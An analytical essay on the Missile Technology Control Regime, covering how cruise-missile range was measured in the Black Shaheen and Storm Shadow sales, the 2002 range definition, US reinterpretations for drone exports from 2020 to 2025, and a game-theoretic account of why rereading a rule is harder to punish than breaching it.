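Only the sea-level figure keeps the missile out of Category I. The middle row is closest to how an air force might use such a weapon. As Gormley explained, a cruise missile can start at a fuel-efficient height and drop close to the ground only when enemy radar might detect it. But manufacturers often quote the range for low flight.

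The effect can be larger in practice. In *Transfer Pathways for Cruise Missiles*, a working paper for an American commission on missile threats, Gormley examined the short-range version of the French Apache, the missile from which the Black Shaheen derived. Its nominal range was 140 km with a 520 kg payload, apparently well below the limit, but Gormley judged that it could comfortably exceed 300 km with the same payload if it flew higher for part of the way.

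Payload creates a similar problem, because a designer can exchange warhead weight for fuel. Suppose another version of the illustrative missile has a 450 kg warhead and 200 kg of fuel, which takes it 400 km at sea level. Its maker can truthfully advertise a payload below 500 kg. But if the owner replaces 50 kg of fuel with 50 kg of warhead, the missile carries 500 kg for 300 km, exactly the Category I threshold. Similarly, a missile that carries 600 kg for 200 km can carry 500 kg for 400 km if its owner replaces 100 kg of warhead with fuel. The space inside the missile for extra fuel limits such swaps.

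Britain accepted this point before the sale. According to Hansard (1996), the official parliamentary record, a trade minister, Phillip Oppenheim, told Parliament in March 1996 that anyone assessing a missile must consider "the ability to trade off range and payload", but he did not mention altitude.

### The Black Shaheen sale

The French company Matra had been developing the Apache, a modular missile whose versions had different ranges but shared one airframe, since 1989. Matra joined British Aerospace in developing a longer-range version, which Britain calls Storm Shadow and France calls SCALP-EG.

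While France was still bidding for the UAE contract, Barrie, a defence journalist, reported in the magazine Flight International that sources close to some MTCR members thought the missile might break the spirit of the Category I rule. They worried that its modular design would make it capable of exceeding the limit. Britain's defence ministry had already rejected the first design of a rival bidder's missile, GEC-Marconi's Centaur, for a similar reason. It believed that the range "could be, too easily increased", and approved only a revised design.

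By April 1998 the United States had protested strongly against the French offer. On 24 November Lagardère, the French group that owned Matra BAe Dynamics jointly with British Aerospace, announced that the UAE had signed a large missile contract with the joint company. MEES's *UAE Purchases Missiles For New Mirage Fighters* (1998) reports that the missiles were for 30 new Mirage fighters and that press estimates of the price ranged from about $1.8 billion to $2.1 billion. Accounts of the Black Shaheen order differ. Times Aerospace's *Hitting on missiles* dates it a year earlier and gives its size as 600 missiles.

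The manufacturer did change the missile for export. Times Aerospace describes a range reduced to 290 km and a certified payload below 500 kg. The range mattered more, because a payload just under 500 kg only moves a missile from Category I to Category II, whereas a range below 300 km takes it out of both.

In *Storm Shadow, Saudi & the MTCR* (2011), a post on Arms Control Wonk, the missile analyst Jeffrey Lewis credits Gormley with explaining that France and Britain got their range figure by calculating it at sea level, although the missile flies a more efficient path at high altitude. Lewis had also seen reports that the maker cut the fuel load, but the US Air Force's intelligence centre still listed a range of more than 250 miles (about 400 km).

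The American reading fits the wording better. The threshold applies to missiles "capable of" carrying the payload over the distance, and a missile that can fly 400 km is capable of flying 300 km, however its owner plans to use it. The sea-level figure does have a military logic, because cruise missiles fly low to avoid radar, and the industry commonly quoted it. The members had also never defined "range", so the sale counts as a reinterpretation, though a weak one. If they had defined the term, the same calculation would have been a breach. Gormley's 1998 paper suggests that confusion over the rules may explain the French decision, but it also calls the decision a breach of the MTCR's most restrictive provision.

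France could instead have accepted that the missile belonged in Category I and argued that the UAE was one of the rare cases in which a member may overcome the presumption of denial. The regime's range and payload limits would then have kept a common meaning. But France would have had to persuade the other members that the sale was exceptional, and it avoided this by using a favourable measurement.

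British factories made parts of the missile, and those parts needed a British licence to go to France for assembly. Ministers said little about the range. When an MP, Jim Cousins, asked in June 1998 about the advantages of revising the MTCR, the Foreign Office minister Tony Lloyd answered that its guidelines were sound and that members kept the detailed lists under review, including for more sophisticated cruise missiles. In January 1999 Michael Wills, a trade minister, told Cousins that Britain had issued no licence for the Black Shaheen or its sub-assemblies. According to Hansard (1999), he expected to license the sub-assemblies for export to France once the parties had agreed and implemented "suitable technical safeguards". When Cousins asked that December for the date of approval, Kim Howells replied that the position was unchanged, as Hansard records.

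Neither of the 1999 answers gave the missile's range, the method of calculating it or any details of the safeguards. The safeguards may have been the changes that brought the declared range down to 290 km, or measures to stop the buyer from reversing those changes. An MP could not have learned from the answers that the government's position depended on an assumption about altitude.

### How the members closed the gap

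After the sale, the members discussed common rules for measuring cruise missiles but had still not agreed on any by the summer of 2002. Gormley called this the most urgent problem for them to fix, because other exporters could exploit the confusion to sell similar missiles. At the Warsaw plenary that September, the 33 members agreed to add definitions of range and payload, and methods for calculating them, to the Annex, the MTCR's control list.

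Exporters must now calculate the range of unmanned aircraft, including cruise missiles, at whatever speed and height burn the least fuel, according to Arms Control Association's *MTCR Closes Some Loopholes* (2002). Range is also measured one way, so a seller cannot quote only how far a reusable drone can fly and still return. Richard Speier, the former American negotiator, told the association that some members had been calculating ranges at inefficient altitudes, and that the new wording "closed some very important loopholes". MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) still has an introductory note on trading range against payload, and it defines payload separately for different types of vehicle, including cruise missiles.

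At 10 km altitude the illustrative missile burns 0.3 kg of fuel per kilometre, so to stay below 300 km under the definition it must carry less than 90 kg of fuel instead of 145 kg. That fuel would take it less than 180 km at sea level. To keep the missile below the limit, a manufacturer now has to give up more than a third of its sea-level range.

This was an amendment, so France and Britain had to consent to it. Consenting probably did them little harm in the short term, since the UAE contract was already in place and the missiles still arrived in 2003, after the members had adopted the definition. The United States had pressed for the change, which settled the rule for later sales but did not stop the UAE sale that had prompted it.

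The fullest official American comment on the new definitions is a Commerce Department letter printed in *Nonproliferation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office. The department acknowledged that differing definitions had weakened controls in the past and predicted that the new ones would "play a useful role" in helping members settle technical questions. Lewis attributes this remark to the State Department, but State's letter in the report deals with checks on how foreign buyers use American exports.

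GAO was less confident. It reported that, even with the new definition, members still disagreed about whether particular cruise missiles "could be modified to achieve greater range". It also found less consensus on restricting cruise missiles than ballistic missiles. Between 1997 and 2002, members nevertheless adopted six of eight American proposals on cruise missile and drone technology, including tighter rules on small, fuel-efficient engines.

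### Storm Shadow for Saudi Arabia

The new definition was tested most clearly when Saudi Arabia sought the same family of missile from Britain. When Matra and British Aerospace first agreed to work together, Barrie had already reported that British Aerospace would lead the bids to both Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

Neither government had confirmed a sale when Lewis assembled the evidence in 2011. Saudi officials were looking for a land-attack cruise missile by January 2005. In October 2006, during talks on upgrading Saudi Arabia's Tornado aircraft, British officials told their American counterparts that the programme would probably include Storm Shadow missiles similar to those in the UAE. In April 2007 a photographer in Britain photographed a Saudi Tornado carrying one. Lewis concluded that the two governments had reached an agreement in late 2009, after which the British manufacturer BAE reported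 £1.2 billion in new weapons orders under the Tornado programme. Industry sources said these orders included Storm Shadow.

Lewis expected an outcry and found almost none. Many in Washington had understood the 2002 definition as preventing any more sales of this missile. Its range at its most efficient altitude was far above 300 km, and the sea-level argument was no longer available. But the definition only determines which rules apply, and the decision remained Britain's under either category. If the Saudi version could carry 500 kg for 300 km, it was in Category I, and Britain could still approve the sale by judging that the case overcame the presumption of denial. If its payload fell short of 500 kg even after allowing for trade-offs, it was in Category II, where members have more freedom.

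It would have been hard to present the sale as a rare exception, because a second Gulf state would be receiving much the same weapon as the first. Britain never had to make that argument in public, since it did not acknowledge the sale. Lewis quotes Barrie, who later observed that after the UAE's Black Shaheen contract, people expected this configuration to serve as "an acceptable baseline" for exports and to address American concerns. The first sale served as a precedent even though the members had rejected the measurement used to justify it.

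Lewis noted that the American company Lockheed Martin could not sell its comparable missile under rules that its competitors were ignoring. Because the members had agreed on how to measure range, a company in that position could at least show that its missile and its competitors' belonged under the same standard, but it could not make the British government apply that standard as strictly as Washington did.

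### BrahMos and the missile a buyer could build

BrahMos, a cruise missile developed jointly by Russia and India, raised a different problem. Russia was an MTCR member and India was not, so Russia's contributions counted as exports. Russia and India declared a range of 290 km. GAO reported in 2004 that other members had questioned Russia's help and called for more discussion of what the missile could do.

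Lewis accepted that BrahMos, as declared, complied with the MTCR's limit, but considered its range easy to extend. Colonel-General Anatoly Mazurkevich, who headed international cooperation at the Russian defence ministry, told an Indian news agency that Russia was "not keen" on selling the missile to third countries, partly because a buyer could easily extend its range beyond 300 km.

The 2002 definition does not settle disputes like the one over BrahMos. It sets the flight assumptions for calculating a missile's range, but that dispute concerned how someone could later modify the missile itself by adding fuel, fitting a lighter warhead or changing its software. Gormley noted in 1998 that it is technically much easier to extend the range of a cruise missile than that of a ballistic missile. The difficulty still varies a great deal. GAO observed that an upgrade has to fit within a missile's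 existing weight, space, electrical and cooling limits, and Gormley thought only a small fraction of the world's roughly 75,000 anti-ship missiles were suitable for conversion to long-range land attack.

Members could write a rule about modification, but it would be harder to apply than one about flight profiles. They would have to specify how much work the modification involves, who does it and with what equipment, and a seller could reasonably dispute each answer. Britain's rejection of the first Centaur design shows that a licensing authority can make this judgement about its own companies. Other members would have much less evidence about a foreign missile, because the seller and buyer keep the relevant design details secret.

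A missile can also be dangerous without reaching the threshold. Gormley pointed out in 2002 that a cruise missile needs much less than 500 kg of payload to deliver a biological agent. Even an accurate measurement would not put a missile with so small a payload in Category I. Gormley proposed extending the presumption of denial to all stealthy cruise missiles with a range above 300 km, whatever their payload.

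In 2016 the members admitted India without requiring it to give up its Category I missiles, which the United States had asked some earlier applicants to do. Both makers of BrahMos are therefore expected to measure it by the 2002 definition when they sell it abroad.

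## How did the United States come to review large drones like fighter aircraft?

The range definition that the MTCR's members adopted in 2002 made it harder to argue that a cruise missile fell outside Category I. Large drones exceed the Category I threshold however they are measured. The MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven drone that the American company General Atomics builds for surveillance and air strikes, can carry much more than 500 kg and fly much further than 300 km. The United States had objected when France chose a favourable measurement for its missile, but from 2017 it looked for a way to exempt drones like the Reaper from the strong presumption of denial. It first tried to amend the rules and, when that failed, reinterpreted them.

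### The amendment that failed

According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), American officials first circulated a paper on drones at the 2017 plenary and gave the regime's technical experts a detailed proposal in March 2018. The proposal kept the 500 kg and 300 km thresholds, but members would treat some drones above them as Category II items, which are not subject to the presumption of denial. This would apply to drones with a maximum speed below 800 km/h, excluding cruise missiles. Known cruise missiles fly faster than that, while most surveillance drones, unmanned helicopters and airships fly slower, so speed was a simple way to separate them. The control list had no method for measuring a drone's speed, so the Americans drafted one, along with a definition of "cruise missile".

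Christopher Ford, then the assistant secretary of state responsible for non-proliferation, later wrote in a State Department paper that members had discussed the idea for more than two years, at five meetings of technical experts, two meetings of a policy forum and two plenaries. As concessions, the Americans lowered the speed limit to 700 km/h, to leave a wider gap below the speed of cruise missiles, and excluded drones designed for stealth. They put a revised version to the October 2019 plenary in Auckland, but members did not reach consensus.

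### The national policy of 2020

On 24 July 2020 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would apply much the same rule to its own exports. Officials would treat a drone above the Category I threshold as a Category II item if its maximum airspeed was below 800 km/h. Ford explained that the limit had returned to 800 km/h from 700 km/h because the national policy already excluded cruise missiles, so the wider gap was unnecessary. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) named General Atomics' Predator and Reaper and Northrop Grumman's Global Hawk as the main aircraft that stood to benefit.

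The Commerce Department, which licenses civilian and dual-use drones, wrote the policy into its regulations on 12 January 2021, in the last days of Trump's first term. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), these drones "will not be subject to a policy of denial". Officials review each application individually, but the presumption of denial returns if the buyer intends to deliver weapons of mass destruction with the drone or might divert it to someone who would. The department justified the change partly by the growth of the commercial drone market, but it expected only about twenty more licence applications a year because few commercial American drones were large enough to be affected. The most important sales were of military drones, which the State Department licenses.

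President Joe Biden's administration kept the policy.

### Ford's defence

Ford made the fullest public case for the new reading, in his paper and in a speech on the day of the announcement. He first noted that the threshold dated from the 1980s, when it was a reasonable test of whether an unmanned vehicle could deliver a nuclear weapon. Manufacturers had since developed many drones that met the threshold but, in his view, posed no such threat. He did not object to the presumption for ballistic missiles or high-performance cruise missiles.

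Ford argued that applying the presumption to slow drones shut members out of a growing market and left outsiders "free to sell whatever they wish to whomever they wish". Those outsiders, especially China, ask fewer questions about what a buyer will do with the aircraft. Ford therefore considered the lost sales bad for non-proliferation as well as for American industry. He also warned that a regime too rigid to adapt might eventually break.

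Ford agreed that an amendment would have been better, because all members would then have used the same speed limit. But a single government can block an amendment indefinitely. In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports Under the MTCR*, Ford (2020) accused at least one member, which he did not name but was probably Russia, of "reflexive opposition to anything the United States proposes". He said the United States would keep pressing for the amendment but would not let the need for consensus stop it from pursuing its interests in the meantime.

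Ford's legal argument was that the MTCR's presumption could be rebutted, because "the central feature of any such presumption is that it can be overcome". He compared it to the presumption of innocence in criminal law. If no evidence could rebut that presumption, no court could convict anyone. American export law also uses rebuttable presumptions, for example in reviewing sales to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. Ford thought most observers had come to make the "category mistake" of treating the MTCR's presumption as a ban, partly because members had said so little about when they considered it rebutted. He presented the American policy as the first clear public account of when a government would consider it overcome.

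Finally, Ford argued that the United States was using discretion that the guidelines had always left to each government, and that the policy was consistent with both the letter and the spirit of the regime.

He said there would still be no presumption of approval, and that officials would still examine the buyer's weapons programmes, require assurances about use and notify other members before Category I exports. He also said they would continue to refuse technology for developing or producing complete Category I drones. The Commerce rule is hard to reconcile with that last promise, because it extends case-by-case review to controlled items for the "design, development, production, or use" of slow drones.

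### The objections

Some of America's closest allies had asked it not to take this step, according to Shephard's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy*. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that opposition among them was "great and widespread". This complicates Ford's account, in which a few obstructive members held up a sensible reform. An ally could support the amendment and still object to the United States acting without one.

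Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, reported that critics mainly worried that other exporters would follow the American example and sidestep the guidelines too. Senator Bob Menendez, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, objected that the policy made human rights abusers more likely to get deadly American weapons. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were among the likely beneficiaries. The United States had previously refused to sell them large armed drones, and both had bombed civilians in Yemen.

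Stohl also doubted that the policy would win much business. She argued that China and Israel already dominated the relevant markets and that buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones, which the Category I rules do not cover.

Good evidence supports Ford's claim about outside suppliers. Dent and Rumley (2025), in *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality*, list Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Egypt and Iraq as American partners that have bought Chinese drones. They note that many countries in the Middle East turned to suppliers like China after the United States repeatedly refused their requests. The refusals did not keep armed drones out of the region, and they reduced Washington's influence over how those governments used them.

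The presumption of denial may not have been the main obstacle to American sales. The Bayraktar drones that Ukraine bought from Turkey before Russia's 2022 invasion carry much less than 500 kg, so the payload of an American equivalent would not have put it in Category I. The 2020 policy relaxed the presumption for large drones, but Washington still withheld them from Ukraine during the war because it feared that Russia would capture the technology.

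Some suppliers outside the MTCR also have export rules. China agreed in 1992 to follow the MTCR's guidelines, although press reports and independent experts identify it as an exporter of Category I drones. Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026) reported in October that exporters would need licences for certain drones, engines, autopilots and related technology under revised rules from 18 November. A commerce ministry spokesperson said that the government would approve applications that met its requirements, so the system apparently has no presumption against sales.

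### Is the threshold out of date?

The strongest evidence for Ford on this point is the threshold's origin. According to Speier's account, a Pentagon working group proposed the figures in June 1983 with a simple nuclear warhead and the Korean peninsula in mind. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* (2025), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reprints the account. The group's definition also included accuracy, but not speed. A slow drone is much easier to shoot down than a missile, which makes it a poor way to deliver a nuclear weapon against a defended target.

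The regime's drafters included drones deliberately. Its description of Category I lists "target drones" and "reconnaissance drones" beside cruise missiles. But the drafters did not foresee how many governments would want such aircraft, or how many countries would make them.

Ford's argument is also mainly about nuclear weapons, but the regime has covered chemical and biological weapons since the early 1990s. Some observers have warned that a hostile government or armed group could use drones to spread chemical or biological agents, and low speed would not hinder this much. Others fear that buyers could convert drones into cruise missiles or use drone technology to build them, although the research organisation RAND played down the risk of conversion in 2014 and 2018. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the speed limit's effect on proliferation was unclear.

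The threshold covers some aircraft that pose little nuclear danger, and there was a good case for amending it. But a government that thinks a rule is outdated still has to show that the existing text permits what it wants to do.

### Can a government rebut a presumption for a whole class of exports?

Ford is right that a presumption is not a ban, since the guidelines leave room for "rare occasions". But the United States decided in advance that the presumption was overcome for every drone below a certain speed, whoever the buyer was.

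Suppose officials could score each application from −10 to +10 by how far the reasons for a sale outweigh the risks. Under ordinary case-by-case review, they approve anything above zero. Under a strong presumption of denial, they might approve only applications above eight. If a drone sale to a reasonably trustworthy buyer scores four, officials refuse it under the presumption and approve it under ordinary review, although they look at the individual case both times. In this example, the 2020 policy lowered the threshold from eight to zero for all slow drones before anyone had applied.

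Ford's comparison with criminal trials undermines his argument. Prosecutors overcome the presumption of innocence with evidence about a particular defendant. If a court declared the presumption overcome for everyone accused of minor theft, it would abolish it for those defendants, even if it promised to judge each case on its merits. Ford came close to conceding that the policy removed the presumption instead of overcoming it when he said in his speech that "all we are doing is exempting them from the strong presumption of denial."

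The criteria in the guidelines point the same way. They ask governments to consider six factors:

- concerns about the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction;
- the buyer's missile and space programmes;
- how much the export could help develop a delivery system;
- the intended use;
- relevant international agreements;
- the risk that terrorists could obtain the item.

An aircraft's speed is mainly relevant to the third. Officials need to know who the buyer is before they can assess its programmes or the intended use.

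A defender could reply that governments often write general rules for recurring questions. If slow drones are poor delivery vehicles whoever owns them, officials would reach the same conclusion every time, so they might as well announce it once. With a published rule, exporters and allies also know what to expect, and favouritism is easier to spot. On this view, the United States examined the relevant facts about slow drones as a class and left other facts, such as the buyer's identity, to individual review.

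This approach gives too little weight to the presumption, though it is a reasonable way to run a licensing office. The guidelines apply the presumption to Category I exports "regardless of their purpose", so a government must treat the export as exceptional and obtain binding assurances even when it is satisfied that the buyer does not intend to deliver weapons of mass destruction. Under the guidelines, a low risk of misuse is therefore necessary for an exception but not sufficient. A drone's slow speed removes one objection to a sale, but it is not the "compelling reason" that Ford himself wrote is needed to overcome the presumption.

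A member that approved one or two sales to close allies under the 2020 policy could still call these exceptions rare, but the policy set no limit on their number. The United States had also asked the regime's members to agree to almost the same change, which suggests that American officials did not at first think the existing text was enough to allow it. Ford answered that an amendment would have given every member the same standard. That would explain why he preferred an amendment, but it does not show that the text already allowed the policy.

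The 2020 decision was therefore a fairly bold reinterpretation. To their credit, American officials argued for it publicly, set a clear numerical limit and tied that limit to the regime's purpose. Their later changes kept fewer of these features.

### From slow drones to trusted partners

Biden signed NSM-28, a national security memorandum on missile exports, on 3 January 2025, less than three weeks before he left office. The White House published a summary four days later but did not release the text. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2025) that the guidance had taken effect immediately.

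According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025), officials would have "increased flexibility for case-by-case review" of some Category I drones, military missiles and space rockets for certain partners with strong export controls. This would help close allies, including Australia and Britain under the AUKUS defence partnership. The administration kept a general policy of not supporting military missile programmes in countries outside the MTCR.

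Unlike Trump's 2020 policy, which singled out a type of aircraft, Biden's memorandum singled out a type of buyer. This fits the guidelines better in one respect, because governments are supposed to consider the recipient. But the memorandum also covered the missiles that Ford had insisted should stay under the traditional presumption of denial.

In *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, Vann Van Diepen, a former American non-proliferation official, compared the memorandum with American policy since 1993 and concluded that it apparently ended a traditional refusal to export any Category I item to countries outside the MTCR. He expected the administration to argue that it was only using its national discretion more broadly. His main concern was space rockets, which use much the same technology as ballistic missiles. The United States had long opposed space-launch programmes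 in Iran and North Korea, arguing that space rockets and ballistic missiles were interchangeable. That argument would be harder to make if Washington supported some non-members' space rockets while still refusing to help their military missile programmes.

### Drones as aircraft

Trump's second administration went further. On 3 September 2025 the State Department told congressional committees that controls had to keep pace with the use of drones in war. On 15 September it announced that it would review requests to export drones in a way "similar to how it reviews requests to export manned fighter aircraft". *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the department presented the change as building on the 2020 policy and Biden's memorandum.

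The comparison matters because the MTCR does not cover crewed aircraft. A country that sells fighter jets does not have to overcome a presumption against the sale, although a fighter can carry a heavy bomb much further than 300 km. American officials would now assess drones under the Conventional Arms Transfer Policy, which covers American arms sales in general and includes non-proliferation among the factors to weigh. The department added that the MTCR "remains an important component of U.S. national security policy".

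The public announcement left the scope of the change unclear. Tom Karako, who directs CSIS's missile defence project, wrote that it covered "certain" drones but said in a discussion a few days later that it covered all of them. Dent and Rumley, who welcomed the new reading, pointed out that the administration had not made clear which drones it would export, or to whom. They wanted it to add strict non-proliferation conditions and stronger oversight.

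The 2025 policy is a weaker reading of the guidelines than the 2020 policy. Ford had argued that slow drones were unsuitable for delivering weapons of mass destruction. In 2025 the department's reasons were reliable deliveries, American competitiveness and the spread of drones on the battlefield. An unnamed official told Reuters that the United States would become the leading supplier of drones and stop leaving the market to Turkey and China. These may be good reasons to sell drones, but they do not explain why a strong presumption of denial should allow drones to be reviewed as if there were no presumption.

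The better defence is that it makes little sense to treat drones differently from fighters. In the discussion recorded in CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025), Kari Bingen, a former Pentagon official, said that the United States trusts its closest allies and some other partners with F-35 fighters but not with Reapers. This is a strong point about conventional warfare, but it is an objection to the founders' decision to treat missiles more like the nuclear weapons they might carry than like other military equipment. The regime's members could reverse that decision by consensus.

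### The sales so far

For many years, the United States exported Category I drones mainly to allies inside the regime. The Congressional Research Service lists France, Italy, Germany and Britain as recipients. The new interpretations were meant to open sales to countries outside the regime, especially in the Gulf.

| Buyer | Aircraft | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 8 MQ-9Bs | American approval in March 2025 |
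| United Arab Emirates | MQ-9Bs for maritime use | Offer still open in November 2025; preliminary agreement on joint production in January 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 130 MQ-9Bs and up to 200 Gambit jet drones | In negotiation in November 2025 |

The MQ-9B is a newer version of the Reaper. Washington approved Qatar's order six months before it adopted the fighter comparison, so not every Gulf sale needed the new reading. The American conditions on the sale to the UAE were a separate obstacle. General Atomics' president, David Alexander, said in November 2025 that they had been lifted a few weeks earlier. In January 2026, General Atomics and the Emirati manufacturer Calidus agreed to explore building the MQ-9B in the UAE, according to *GA-ASI and Calidus Sign MOU To Collaborate on Co-Production of MQ-9B* (2026).

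Saudi Arabia is the most important test. In May 2025 a spokesman told Breaking Defense (2025) that the company was discussing a package of as many as 200 aircraft, as part of the $142 billion in defence deals that Trump announced on his visit to the Gulf. Reuters reported that the State Department's policy change that September cleared the way for more than 100 MQ-9s that the kingdom had requested in the spring. By November the talks also covered Gambits, which are designed to fly alongside crewed fighters, according to Breaking Defense's *Saudis could buy up to 200 CCA drones, in addition to MQ-9s*. Alexander said that the package would include some production in Saudi Arabia.

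These figures come mostly from the seller, which has an interest in sounding confident. No American approval of the Saudi drones appears to have become public by early December 2026. Reuters' *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported that the State Department approved a possible sale of F-35s to the kingdom on 17 September, a year after Washington decided to treat large drones like fighters.

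The Gambit sale could take the policy well beyond its original limits. In 2020 Ford promised that "advanced unmanned combat aerial vehicles" would remain effectively unavailable for export except on rare occasions. Selling one buyer 200 of these jet-powered combat drones would be hard to reconcile with that promise if the export version meets the Category I threshold.

Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI* reported in July 2026 that General Atomics had signed MQ-9B deals worth $12 billion. At least some of those deals were with customers inside the regime, so the total does not measure the effect of the new readings. Karako complained that officials carried out the 2020 policy at a "glacial" pace and perhaps never as the White House intended. So far, trade with the Gulf states has changed more slowly than the formal rule.

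The Commerce Department has also relaxed separate national security controls on commercial drones. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026) describes an August rule that raised one control threshold from 30 minutes of flying time to three hours. Drones below the MTCR's limits can benefit from the change without anyone reinterpreting the missile guidelines.

### Dropping the presumption for missiles

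Van Diepen warned in February 2018 that special treatment for drones could make it easier to justify relaxing the rules on ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads. Seven years later, Karako called for much the same relaxation. He welcomed the September 2025 change but considered it "wholly insufficient", and argued that the United States should deliberately supply its allies with more missiles as well as drones.

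He begins by accepting that the regime once worked. It raised the cost of missile programmes modelled on the Soviet Scud and helped to slow or end some of them, including in Iraq, South Africa and Brazil. This worked because Western countries controlled much of the technology, and because a ballistic missile programme was then a good sign that a government wanted nuclear weapons, since inaccurate missiles needed a very destructive warhead to be useful. Precise guidance has made conventional missiles effective, so many governments now want them for ordinary military reasons. Iran and North Korea, once targets of the controls, now supply Russia.

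Karako also argued that American refusals had encouraged allies and partners such as Turkey, South Korea and Israel to build their own industries. He objected that Washington urges allies to acquire more long-range weapons but keeps a presumption against selling them such weapons. He wanted it to embrace "proliferation as policy" towards its allies. CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies* adds that stronger conventional missiles could help dissuade allies from seeking their own nuclear weapons.

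Van Diepen, by contrast, argued that helping other countries with missiles, drones and space rockets would eventually create competitors that undercut American companies. He also thought that looser American rules would make it harder for the United States to object when other governments invoked national discretion to arm their own friends. Karako answers that Russia and China pay little attention to such norms. This argument is weaker than it appears, because the regime mainly restrains its own members' exports, and it affects buyers whether or not they respect it.

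Karako criticised the strong presumption of denial rather than claiming that the guidelines already permit what he wants, and suggested that the United States should perhaps leave the regime. He also supported a bill, introduced in Congress two years in a row, that would remove the presumption from American practice. Ford had defended his policy as a way of applying the presumption. If a law abolished it, American officials would have nothing to interpret, and other members would have good grounds to call the result a breach.

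## Why is a rereading harder to punish than a breach, and does it spread?

The members of a supplier regime are its only enforcers. They can accuse a member of breaking its promise when it openly makes a sale that violates a guideline, but if it claims that the guideline allows the sale, they have to win that argument first, and some may prefer to avoid it.

### Why members keep promises that no court enforces

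Informal agreements between governments are common, and Abbott and Biersteker report in *Informal Governance in World Politics* that the number of informal international institutions has grown rapidly since the 1990s. The legal scholar Guzman finds it puzzling that states so often design agreements that make their own promises less credible, since international law already offers few ways to enforce those promises.

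*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) describes "hard" law as precise and legally binding, with a third party such as a court to apply it. Agreements become softer as states relax any of these features. Supplier regimes have no binding obligations and no third party, and their precision varies from rule to rule.

*Why are some international agreements informal?* (Lipson, 1991) argues that treaties discourage governments from breaking promises, though they do not bind states as contracts bind companies. A government that ratifies a treaty publicly stakes its reputation for reliability, which it needs for future agreements. It stakes less on an informal agreement, whose promises are less visible and more ambiguous. Governments often want informal agreements because they can conclude them quickly, avoid a fight over ratification, and later modify or drop them.

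Lipson adds that some violations damage a government's reputation less than others. Other governments may excuse a violation if someone else broke the agreement first, if circumstances have changed, or if the terms were ambiguous. A government that reinterprets a rule offers the excuse of ambiguity from the start. Ford's defence of the American drone policy also relied heavily on changed circumstances.

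Governments also keep informal promises because they want others to keep theirs. In a 1985 article, the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued that states cooperate more readily when each can respond in kind to the other's conduct and both expect to keep dealing with each other. In a supplier regime, each member gives up some sales in return for the others refusing the same buyers.

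### A simple repeated game

Suppose that Arland and another member, Dornia, are the only two suppliers of a sensitive item. Each decides every year whether to follow the guidelines. Three numbers describe what a supplier gets in a year:

- R = 3 if both follow the guidelines;
- T = 5 if it sells against the guidelines while the other still holds back;
- P = 1 if both have abandoned the guidelines.

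A fourth number, δ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much Arland cares about the future. If δ is 0.9, a benefit next year is worth nine-tenths as much to Arland as the same benefit now.

Dornia threatens to abandon the guidelines for good if it recognises a sale by Arland as a deviation. The probability that it does so is q. Otherwise, the two carry on as before. A single sale gains Arland T − R straight away. If Dornia recognises the deviation, Arland loses R − P in every later year. Next year's loss has a weight of δ, the following year's has a weight of δ², and so on, which adds up to δ/(1−δ). Arland therefore does at least as well by following the guidelines when:

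δq/(1−δ) ≥ (T−R)/(R−P)

With these numbers the right-hand side is 2/2 = 1, so δ must be at least 1/(1+q).

| Chance that Dornia recognises the deviation (q) | Lowest δ at which Arland follows the guidelines |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 |

An open breach is close to the first row, and a reinterpretation is lower down because Dornia may accept the reading or doubt its own objection. If Arland's δ were 0.7, it would not commit a breach, but it would reinterpret the rule if it thought there was only a one in four chance that Dornia would treat the reinterpretation as a deviation. The sale, the profit and the threatened punishment are the same in both cases.

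Lipson's work also suggests that δ is likely to be low during a war or an economic crisis, because governments then care more about the present and their reputation for keeping promises counts for less. Russia's nuclear industry depended on foreign orders when Moscow sold fuel for Tarapur.

The game becomes harsher if one accepted sale sets a precedent. Suppose that, once Dornia lets the first sale pass, Arland can use the same reading every year without any further risk. It then gets 5 a year if Dornia accepts the reading and 1 a year if Dornia does not, compared with 3 for following the guidelines. The condition becomes:

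δq ≥ (T−R)/(T−P) = 1/2

If q is 1, Arland follows the guidelines when δ is at least 0.5. But if q is one half or less, Arland will reinterpret the rule at any δ below 1, even if it is very patient. Members that want to stop a reading therefore gain most by contesting it the first time someone uses it.

### How real regimes differ from the game

The game assumes two equal suppliers with the same fixed payoffs. It also assumes that the injured supplier can decide alone whether a deviation has occurred, and that it will punish the deviation totally and permanently. Supplier regimes depart from all of these assumptions, mostly in ways that weaken punishment.

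*The dilemma of informal governance with outside option as solution* (Verdier 2015) explains why the threat of punishment depends on precise rules. Players can sustain cooperation by threatening each other only if they agree on what counts as defection and what punishment is fair. In Verdier's model, two governments list situations that may arise and agree in advance whose preference will prevail in each. In situations they leave vague, each claims the reading that suits it, and neither benefits. The joint value of the agreement therefore rises with the share of situations they settle precisely.

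The same vagueness makes retaliation risky. If Arland sincerely believes its reading, it will see Dornia's retaliation as the real breach and retaliate in turn. Verdier warns that players who disagree about punishment can get stuck in endless defection. A third party could settle the disagreement, but supplier regimes have not appointed one.

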